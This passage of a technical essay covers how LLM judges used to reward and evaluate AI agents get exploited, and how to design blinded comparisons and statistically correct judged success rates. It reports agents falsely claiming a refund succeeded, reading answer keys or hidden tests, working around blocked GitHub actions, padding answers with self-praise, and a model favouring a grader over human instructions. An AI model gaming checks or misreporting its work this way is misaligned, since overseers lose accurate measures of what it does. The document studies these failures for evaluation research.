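Nothing in this cycle checks whether a refund exists. Suppose the airline's payment system is down, so none of the eight attempts can succeed. In seven of them the agent admits this, and in one it tells the customer that the money is on its way. If the judge passes only the attempt with the false claim, that attempt gets the only positive advantage in the group.

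Training an agent against a lenient judge can raise the judge's false accept rate, f, even if the judge never changes. The judge from the earlier example passes 5% of honest failures and 45% of false successes. If three quarters of the agent's failures are honest, f is 15%. Out of 100 failures, the judge passes about 4 honest ones and 11 false successes, so three quarters of the rewarded failures are false successes. If the agent's later failures resemble the rewarded ones, f rises to 35%. After a second round it is 44%, close to the ceiling of 45%.

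In general, if a judge accepts some kinds of failure more readily than others, one round of this selection changes the rate to

f′ = f + V/f,

where V is the variance of the acceptance rates across the agent's failures. In the example V is 0.03, so f′ = 0.15 + 0.03/0.15 = 0.35. The rate stays the same only if the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often. Real training is messier, since it also turns some failures into successes and an agent can't copy every rewarded run. But an f measured before training will tend to be too low afterwards.

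### Reward, filter and final examiner

A judge can have three uses in the development of an agent. As a reward, it repeatedly grades the agent's latest attempts, and the agent adapts to its verdicts. As a filter, it picks runs from an existing collection, and the developer trains the agent to imitate them, as Wei and colleagues did for desktop tasks. Because those runs already exist, the agent has less opportunity to discover what the judge will accept, but it still learns from any failures the judge passes. As a final examiner, the judge grades the finished agent, and its verdicts affect the agent only if the developer uses them to choose between checkpoints.

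When a developer uses the same judge to train and evaluate an agent, the agent's score can rise even if its work hasn't improved. Out of 100 runs on tasks that the agent can't do at all, the judge in the example would pass 15 before training and 35 after one round of selection. The developer would see a gain of 20 percentage points, even though no run succeeded before or after training.

Blinding doesn't prevent this. The judge gives each run the same verdict whether or not it knows which arm the run came from, so the whole gain is a failure effect. A second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would prevent it. If that judge passed 15% of honest failures and 15% of false successes, it would report 15 passes both times. But such a judge may be hard to find, since LLM judges tend to make mistakes on the same runs.

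### Which errors training finds

A judge may accept many kinds of bad work, but training can only reinforce the kinds that the agent produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which exploit an agent will learn first by multiplying how often the agent produces each exploit by how often the judge accepts it. The paper calls this product, scaled to a training step of 256 responses, the exploit's exposure. For example, an exploit that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the agent tries only once in 1,000 responses, would earn about 0.2 rewards per step. An exploit that the judge accepts only 30% of the time, but that the agent tries once in 100 responses, would earn about 0.8, so the agent should learn it first.

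To test this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared the model's answer with the correct one, while a separate program checked the answers without affecting training. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty or formulaic response that contained no real mathematics. The model almost never produced these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them at various rates.

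The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false accept rate in only 6 of those runs, and was the exploit the model had produced most often in only 2.

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would resist exploitation. On hard problems, the agent exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one.

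All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the model solved about 17% of the time before this experiment. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time. The advantage formula helps to explain the difference. If the judge accepts a share q of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted response's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one accepted in its group of eight, but 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. A false accept therefore has the most influence on tasks the agent can't yet do, which are usually the ones a developer most wants it to learn.

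In four further runs, a programmed rule rejected one of the exploits, and the model learned another. Lyu and colleagues had correctly predicted which one in three of the four runs.

The fine-tuning limits what these results show about ordinary training. In the control runs without planted exploits, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which exploit a model learns first once it sometimes produces several, but not about how often models find exploits on their own.

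### What carries over to new tasks

An agent might learn an exploit that works only on its training tasks, and testing it on new tasks would then reveal the problem. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

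In one experiment, the grader accepted a fixed, arbitrarily chosen 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36% of those to new questions. The model had memorised which wrong answers earned a reward for each training question. A developer who measured the share of wrong answers accepted before training would have got less than half the later figure for the training questions, but about the right figure for new ones.

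When a judge wrongly rejected most answers in one category, Llama learned to refuse new questions in that category. The judge doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and rejected 11 of the 12 correct ones that Llama gave to the training questions. After training, Llama refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. The researchers also took a less strict judge's verdicts and changed only the ones on those 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the new questions when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

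Those were false rejections, so they are only indirect evidence about lenient judges. But the same study found that rewarding the form of an answer also changed how the model answered new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model's answers to these questions were longer in all eight runs. An agent can add a confident claim of completion to almost any report, so a judge that rewards such claims would probably teach the agent to make them on new tasks too.

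### When judged and real quality diverge

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often have a judge score each response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and use the score as the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in such a judge. The reward was the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise in the response. The researchers tracked the ordinary score separately as their measure of quality.

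Qwen3-4B was trained on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, with four biases for each. In six of the eight combinations, the reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature.

The model learned a bias sooner if the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. In the instruction-following runs, certain words were slightly more common in good answers, and the model began exploiting them around step 116. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until around step 478. A developer who stopped checking after 200 steps would miss the self-praise.

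On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bias lowered its score to 36.1. Training with two other biases raised it slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4, but both gains were less than half the gain without a planted bias.

Another LLM judge can miss the damage, as it did with the models trained on instruction following. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers.

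| Qwen3-4B | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model trained with the self-praise bonus was the worst of the three at following instructions, yet it had the highest Arena-Hard score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator happened to reward the habits the model had learned. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, but a developer who used it as the final test would not have noticed that the model followed instructions poorly.

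An experiment that plants a bias in the judge can't show how badly an ordinary judge would fail. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an unmodified judge, GPT-4o mini, to train Qwen3-8B on medical questions. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from another benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

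Constant leniency can't explain this. If s and f don't change and s is greater than f, judged success can rise only when real success rises. So when one judge's score goes up and the other's goes down, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. In principle, that could be the stronger judge, but Yang and colleagues think it wasn't, because the model's answers had become more uniform and template-like, and because of which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly marked as met.

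The researchers proposed leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut always earns a reward. On the science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more quality, but finding it takes a second judge, and the one they used costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

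Most of these models wrote short answers rather than carrying out long tasks. Evidence from agents supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes coding agents trained by Qwen's developers. When the developers blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. Rogero also cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, in which the model o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over human instructions during training.

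### Possible remedies

Some judges are very good at recognising exploits. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and test files that the agents could read and change. LLM judges then read each problem and the submitted program and decided whether the agent had really tried to solve the problem. On the 145 unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 made one.

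That is strong evidence that these judges rarely accuse an honest agent, because the test covered two agents' work on all 145 problems. It is much weaker evidence that they catch exploits, because the collection contained only 12. The paper's percentages imply that just four of those were on unambiguous problems. The rest were on the nine ambiguous problems, where every judge made mistakes. A judge that misses a third of exploits would still catch all four about one time in five. People also reviewed few of the submissions that no judge or test had flagged, so they may have missed some exploits.

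More importantly, nobody had trained these agents against these judges. Lyu and colleagues' judges were also accurate on the untrained model's ordinary answers (the six they measured had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99), but some still failed during training. Judges can also be much worse outside programming. In *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the best of 13 systems for judging whether a robot had completed its task reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77.

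A developer could retrain the judge on the agent's current runs so that it learns from the failures the agent now produces. But each round of retraining needs new reference grades from people or a state check, and the agent may change faster than people can supply them. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit took hold only 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first.

Another option is to reward a run only if several judges all pass it. If three judges each accept 30% of failures and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 2.7%. But if a tenth of the failures fool every judge, unanimity can't bring f below 10%, and training will favour those failures. Requiring unanimity also rejects more good runs. Three judges that each accept 95% of successes would together accept only 86% if their errors were independent.

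Yue and Vance tested a majority vote of five judges, but it did not help with questions about former capitals. The judges doubted the same answers, and the two trained models refused 85% and 95% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Requiring a unanimous vote would probably have been no better, since one doubtful judge would be enough to reject an answer.

Gu and colleagues argued in *Mobile-R1* that GPT-4o's ranking of attempts at the same task matters more than their absolute scores. That holds when leniency raises every score equally, but the ranking is still biased if GPT-4o favors something that varies between attempts, such as a confident claim.

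GRPO can magnify a judge's weak preference. Suppose four failed attempts score 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 because the judge slightly prefers the wording of the last one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the last attempt gets an advantage of 1.5, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. In experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, models learned to exploit their judges even though GRPO only compared responses within groups.

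Developers can also reduce their dependence on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents operating computers often leave evidence that a program can check, such as a confirmed database transaction, and describes a trend towards combining several kinds of reward. A reward that required both a database record and a judge's approval would stop the agent from being rewarded for a refund that never happened, although the agent could still mislead the judge about anything the database doesn't record.

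### How to count exploits

Even when reviewers identify every exploit, someone has to decide how to score it. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's researchers run the agent six times on each task. They use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible exploits, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores.

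METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
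|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and its set of tasks is unreliable above about 16 hours. But the choice of rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold for the same model and runs.

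The rule for scoring exploits can also create a false gain from training. Suppose an agent honestly completes 50 of 100 tasks both before and after training, but the number of exploits rises from 5 to 20. Counting exploits as successes raises the score from 55% to 70%. Discarding them raises it from 53% (50 of 95) to 63% (50 of 80), because the agent would otherwise have failed the discarded runs. Counting them as failures gives 50% both times.

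That rule can understate what the agent is able to do. If training also led the agent to take shortcuts on 10 tasks that it could have completed honestly, its score would fall to 40%, even though it could do as much as before. The lower score would still fairly describe how the agent behaves. A developer who reports all three figures lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the rule.

Sometimes it isn't obvious what counts as an exploit. Rogero cites an audit in which Cursor, a coding tool company, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software tasks. A model auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful runs. That might satisfy someone who just wants a bug fixed, but it would not satisfy a researcher measuring the agent's programming ability.

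An agent's answers can also be correct while its score is meaningless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated systems that repeatedly rewrote agents' prompts to raise the agents' scores, mostly on legal and commercial documents. Some agents reached a 100% pass rate by reading answer keys stored in their working environment. Without the keys, their true pass rate was 68%. A judge that saw only the final answers would have had no reason to fail them, and hiding the agent's name would not have helped.

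Wahi's remedy is to run agents in an isolated environment without answer keys, and to let mechanical checks overrule an LLM judge. But mechanical checks can also have loopholes. In another case, an optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. It replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5 every time. This happened to reduce the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement. Wahi now also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score shows that the agent has cheated.

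## Designing a blinded comparison of an agent before and after training

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took unusual care in *K-Bench* to hide which model had produced each run, yet one of their judges still seems to have favoured its own work. In August 2026 they gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, an online scientific agent. For example, a user might attach gene-activity data and ask which genes differ between two groups. None of the requests came with a correct answer.

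Each model attempted each request once, giving 1,602 runs. Three agent judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5, scored every run from 0 to 10, where 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. The judges saw the request, the final answer and a log of the tool calls and errors, and they opened an average of four of the agent's files per run. Their access was read-only, and the researchers checked afterwards that the files had not changed.

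To blind the judges, the researchers replaced folder names with codes and removed the names of models and their makers from the agents' text. They also withheld the cost of each run, because the price per token can identify the maker. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were among the nine models tested, so each also scored its own unlabelled runs. The table shows the average scores of the top two models.

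| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol's runs | Claude Opus 5's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.61 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came first by 0.42 points before rounding. Without its own vote, Claude Opus 5 would have come first.

Brueckner and colleagues calculated a judge's self-preference as

A model judge's self-preference is the gap between its average score for its own runs and its average score for other models' runs, minus the gap between the other judges' average scores for those same two sets of runs.

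Taking the difference between a judge's scores for its own runs and its scores for other models' runs cancels its overall strictness. Subtracting the same difference in the other judges' scores allows for the real quality of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 2.84 points above other models' runs, while the other judges put that gap at 2.01 points, so its self-preference was 0.83 points, compared with 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

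The extra 0.83 points GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself are about twice its lead over Claude Opus 5. But it was one of three judges, so those points raised its average by only 0.28, and it would still be in first place without them. Removing all of its scores puts Claude Opus 5 ahead because GPT-5.6 Sol also gave Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points less than the other judges did.

The formula probably understates the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge, but it couldn't mark the weakest models down much because their scores were already low. It scored the four stronger models from other makers an average of 1.5 points lower than the other judges did, and itself only 0.2 points lower. By that comparison, its excess for its own runs is about 1.3 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same maker, the excess is 1.1 points.

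A judge's favouritism towards its own model family would explain this, but so would a real difference in standards between judges. The judges flagged exaggerated claims in 6% of assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 10% of Luna's and 33% of Claude Opus 5's. A judge that penalises exaggeration heavily would therefore score the two GPT models relatively well, whoever made them. Human grades could help distinguish between these explanations, but no human scored any of the runs. The study also had no unblinded condition, so it can't show how much the blinding helped.

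All the authors work for K-Dense, which sells the scientific agent. None of the nine models is theirs, so they have no obvious reason to favour one. However, the company may benefit from a finding that general models fall short on scientific work.

### The design, step by step

A developer who wants to compare an agent before and after training can use much of this method, with some changes:

1. **Give both versions the same tasks, tools and time limits.** Otherwise, easier tasks could look like better work. The tasks should be new to the agent, and each version should attempt each task several times, because a single attempt can't separate ability from luck. The developer should also keep tasks that one version refuses. Brueckner and colleagues dropped 22 of the 200 requests they had sampled because at least one model refused them. In a before-and-after comparison, that would hide the fact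 that training had taught the agent to refuse.
2. **Shuffle the runs from both arms and give each run its own code.** If a judge grades all the old runs first and becomes stricter over time, the new version will look worse than it is.
3. **Remove checkpoint names and dates from everything the judge can open.** Costs and running times should go too if training has changed them, because they can also identify the version.
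4. **Use a judge that had no role in training.** The agent may have learned to satisfy the judge that rewarded it. The judge also shouldn't be either version of the agent or a close relative, since K-Bench's blinding didn't prevent an apparent self-preference. A human judge shouldn't be one of the people who trained the agent.
5. **Don't mention the hypothesis or the consequences.** The judge only needs to know what counts as success.
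6. **Decide in advance how to settle disputed runs.** In K-Bench, a majority of judges considered 75% of Claude Opus 5's runs fully successful, compared with 71% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If all three judges had to agree, the figures were 23% and 56%. Someone who chose the rule after seeing these results could choose the winner.
7. **Keep the list of codes from the judges until every verdict is final.** A judge who learns the answers early can use them on the remaining runs, or go back and change a verdict.

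*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system that enforces the last step with software. A user submits a computer task, and two agents attempt it at the same time on identical desktops. A judge watches both recordings and picks the better attempt, declares a tie, calls both unacceptable, or abstains. The server shuffles which agent appears on which side and withholds their identities until the judge votes. The system excludes a comparison from the ratings if the text shown to the judge names a model, and it publishes the number of exclusions.

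CoArena also assigns three judges to a random share of comparisons when it creates them, and settles disputes by a fixed rule. An agent wins only if more than half of the judges choose it, rather than the other agent, a tie or "both unacceptable". Drawing the sample in advance matters because comparisons that happen to attract several judges may be unusually short or popular. Kovuru and Jannu report no measured results for CoArena, so their paper offers useful rules but no evidence that they work.

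Two of those rules need changing for a before-and-after comparison. CoArena covers many agents, but a developer comparing only two versions shouldn't reveal which was which after each vote, because a few reveals could teach the judge to recognise the trained agent. Removing an agent's name from the text is also better than excluding the run. If training makes the agent introduce itself by name more often, exclusions will remove more of the trained agent's runs, and perhaps mostly runs of a certain kind.

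Side-by-side voting also doesn't show whether either agent finished the task, because a judge can pick a winner even when both agents failed to issue a refund. The audit and correction described below therefore use pass-or-fail verdicts on single runs.

### What style, length and formatting still reveal

An agent's habits may still identify it after a developer has removed every name. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, reduced the runs of 111 coding systems to eight measures, such as the share of actions spent reading files and how often the agent checked its work after an edit. They left out the outcome, the number of actions and the names of the tools. They compared each system's profile on one half of the software projects with all the systems' profiles on the other half. The closest match was the right system 85.1% of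 the time, compared with 0.9% by chance.

Some of that success could come from the systems having attempted different tasks. But in a smaller test, 16 systems attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. Matching profiles across languages identified the right system 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

These profiles average many runs, but a judge reads one run at a time. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, identified the agent behind a single unseen run with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% by chance. Some of the agents follow a nearly fixed procedure, which makes them easy to recognise. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which used the same agent software, were much harder to tell apart.

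Two checkpoints of one agent may be even harder to tell apart. Oderinwale found that a model trained on another model's runs had picked up some of its habits, and their patterns of action differed about half as much as those of other pairs. But habits can also change sharply between versions. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, 22.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's test commands used an option that shortens the output, compared with 99.8% of Claude Opus 5's. A judge who noticed this could guess the version from one command.

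Prose can reveal just as much about which model wrote it. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a small classifier identified which model had written a political analysis with an F1 of 0.978, even though the models' assigned roles limited their style. A judge that hasn't been trained to tell the models apart might not notice the differences the classifier used.

A developer can remove some of these cues by deleting greetings, converting every report to plain text and putting all tool calls in one format. Length is harder to hide because cutting a long report may remove evidence. Standard formatting wouldn't hide the habits Badertdinov and Golubev measured, because their method translated each command into a general type of action before measuring them.

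If only the result matters, the judge doesn't need to see the agent's steps. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that two agents can produce the same correct patch after inspecting, editing and testing the code in different ways. A judge who sees only the patch can't recognise an agent by those steps, though the patch may contain other clues.

### Asking judges to guess the arm

The developer can test the blinding by asking judges which arm they think each run came from. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes the same test in medicine, though most trials don't run it. Researchers may question patients, investigators or the people who assess outcomes, and may offer "I don't know" as an answer.

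A common measure is Bang's blinding index, which researchers calculate separately for each arm:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

A value of 1 means every guess was right, 0 means there were as many right guesses as wrong ones, and −1 means every guess was wrong. Researchers generally accept values up to 0.30, according to *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, a pilot trial of chiropractic treatment.

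The blinding index can differ between the two arms. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, patients guessed whether they had received a procedure on the lining of the womb or a placebo. In the procedure group, 89 guessed right, 18 guessed wrong and 32 didn't know, for an index of 0.51. In the placebo group, the numbers were 72, 40 and 27, for an index of 0.23. Averaging the two groups would have hidden how many of the treated patients had worked out their treatment.

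Assessors can also work out who received the treatment. In *Effect of percutaneous electrical stimulation with high-frequency alternating currents at 30 kHz*, the assessor's index was 0.48 for people who received the treatment and 0.46 for those who received a sham. The researchers concluded that the assessor's blinding had failed.

According to *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia*, there is no agreed way to ask the question or analyse the answers, but researchers have to plan the test before the study begins. Human judges should guess which version of the agent produced each run after they finish grading, because the question might prompt them to look for clues. An LLM judge can guess in a fresh conversation, so the question can't affect its verdict.

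Correct guesses don't always mean the blinding has failed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks before training and 60% after. A judge that doesn't recognise the agent's style guesses "after" for every success and "before" for every failure. Its index is 0.20 in both arms, because 60% of its guesses are right and 40% are wrong.

To check for this, the developer can compare guesses about runs with the same real outcome. Among the failures, this judge always guesses "before", so its index is 1 for the untrained agent and −1 for the trained one. The average is zero, which is correct because the judge can't tell the two agents apart when the outcome is the same.

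If judges can still identify the arm, the developer should ask them what gave it away, remove that cue unless it is evidence needed for grading, and have new judges grade the runs. If judges can't identify the arm, that is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because a judge may prefer the trained agent's writing style without recognizing it as the trained agent's.

### Checking a sample from each arm

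The developer therefore also needs an audit, in which experts check a random sample of runs from each of four groups: runs that the judge passed and runs that it failed, before and after training. The experts should receive the runs mixed together, without knowing whether a run came from before or after training or whether the judge passed it.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 runs of the trained agent, and the judge passed 590 and failed 410. The experts check 100 from each group. They find that 64 of the passed runs and 5 of the failed ones were real successes. Scaled up to all the runs in each group, the results are:

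| Trained agent | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 378 | 212 | 590 |
| Judge failed | 20 | 390 | 410 |
| Total | 398 | 602 | 1,000 |

The judge's true accept rate, s, is 378 out of 398, or 0.95. Its false accept rate, f, is 212 out of 602, or 0.35. The agent really succeeded on about 40% of its tasks.

Calculating these rates directly from the 200 audited runs would be a mistake, because the sample contains a larger share of runs that the judge failed than the full set does. The experts found 131 failures in the sample, and the judge had passed 36 of them. This gives an f of 0.27, which is too low. With this f and an s calculated the same way, the correction described next would put the agent's success rate at 48% instead of 40%.

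Experts also make mistakes, and the audit can't correct any that they share with the judge.

### Correcting the judged success rates

Once the developer knows s and f, the formula for judged success, q = s·p + f·(1 − p), can be solved for the real success rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

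In the earlier example, judged success rose from 47% to 59% although real success stayed at 40%. The judge passed 95% of real successes in both arms, but its false accept rate rose from 0.15 to 0.35. With a separate f for each arm, the correction gives

before: (0.47 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.40
after: (0.59 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.40.

The false gain disappears. But suppose the developer combines the audits and uses the average f of 0.25 for both arms:

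before: (0.47 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.31
after: (0.59 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.49.

The correction raises the false gain from 12 points to 17, because using the same s and f for both arms divides the judged gain by s − f. This is right when the judge's error rates are the same in both arms and its errors have shrunk a real gain, but it also enlarges a gain that comes from a change in the error rates.

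A judge's error rates on one set of comparisons may not hold for another, though reusing the rates saves the expense of new expert labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to measure how often pairs of reviewers made similar points. The researchers measured the judge's errors on a sample built around AI reviews, then used the same rates to correct the results for pairs of human reviewers. They acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether the rates carry over.

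Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's pass rate and adds the average difference between the experts' grades and the judge's on a random sample of runs. For the trained agent, the experts' success rate would be about 19 points below the judge's, so the estimate is 59 − 19 = 40%. A refinement called PPI++ uses

p = e + λ·(q − a),

where e is the success rate that the experts found in the sample, a is the judge's pass rate on the same sample, q is its pass rate on all the runs, and λ is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the experts pass 42% of the sample, the judge passes 62% of it and 59% of all the runs, and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.42 + 0.6 × (0.59 − 0.62), or about 40%. The sample happened to contain slightly too many runs that the judge liked, and the formula adjusts for that. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and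 the estimate relies on the experts.

Fiedler compared these methods on the multiple-choice answers described earlier, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two methods.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| No correction | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
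| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.2 (+9 to +20) | −0.7 (−5 to +3) |

Using the same error rates for both models made both comparisons worse. Using separate rates removed most of the error in biology, but Mistral barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ did best overall, though it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

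The maths result suggests that a statistical test is not a reliable way to justify shared error rates. Fiedler's confidence interval for the difference in s − f between the two models included zero, but the shared correction still roughly doubled the error.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it still works when the audited runs have a different success rate from the rest, as long as s and f are the same. In their simulations, prediction-powered inference became biased when the success rates differed. Fiedler objects that s and f often differ between models. Both are reasons not to use an audit of the untrained agent to correct the trained agent's results, since training may change both the success rate and the judge's errors. The developer can avoid both problems by drawing a new random sample from each arm.

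### How many runs to audit

The correction can't be more precise than the audit behind it. For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of runs the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the audit. Grading more runs with the judge shrinks only the first term. The division by (s − f)² means that a poor judge magnifies every source of uncertainty.

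The next table applies this to the 47-to-59 example, giving the 95% margin of error for the difference between the arms. It assumes that the experts are always right and that the judge has graded enough runs to make the first term negligible.

| Runs audited in each arm | Experts' grades alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±14.9 points | ±9.7 points |
| 400 | ±6.8 points | ±7.5 points | ±4.9 points |
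| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±4.7 points | ±3.1 points |

With 100 audited runs in each arm, even PPI++ couldn't reliably distinguish a real gain of 9 points from no gain. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. At the pace of Sun and colleagues' annotators, auditing 400 runs per arm would take over 600 hours.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does slightly worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the audit only to estimate s and f, and does not use how many audited runs succeeded. Scaling up the passed and failed groups separately, as in the audit above, uses that information and is about as precise as PPI++.

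Lee and colleagues work out how good a judge must be before their method beats the experts' grades alone. A judge that is equally good at recognising successes and failures must get at least about 85% of each right, even in the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

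The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. In that example, the judged success rate equals the false accept rate, so the estimated success rate is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the paper's variance formula would give an interval of about 18 points with the same judge and 200 labels.

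A developer can get more from a fixed budget by checking more runs from the group where the judge's verdicts are less reliable. In the example, the judge is wrong about 36% of the trained agent's passed runs but only 5% of its failed ones, so the best split is roughly three passed runs for every failed one. A small pilot audit can show which group needs more checking. The developer still has to check some failed runs to estimate s.

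The developer should report both the raw and the corrected success rates, with s, f and the audit size for each arm. The confidence interval should reflect uncertainty in the audit as well as in the judged runs, and its calculation should keep the two versions' attempts at each task together. If s − f is close to zero in either arm, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.
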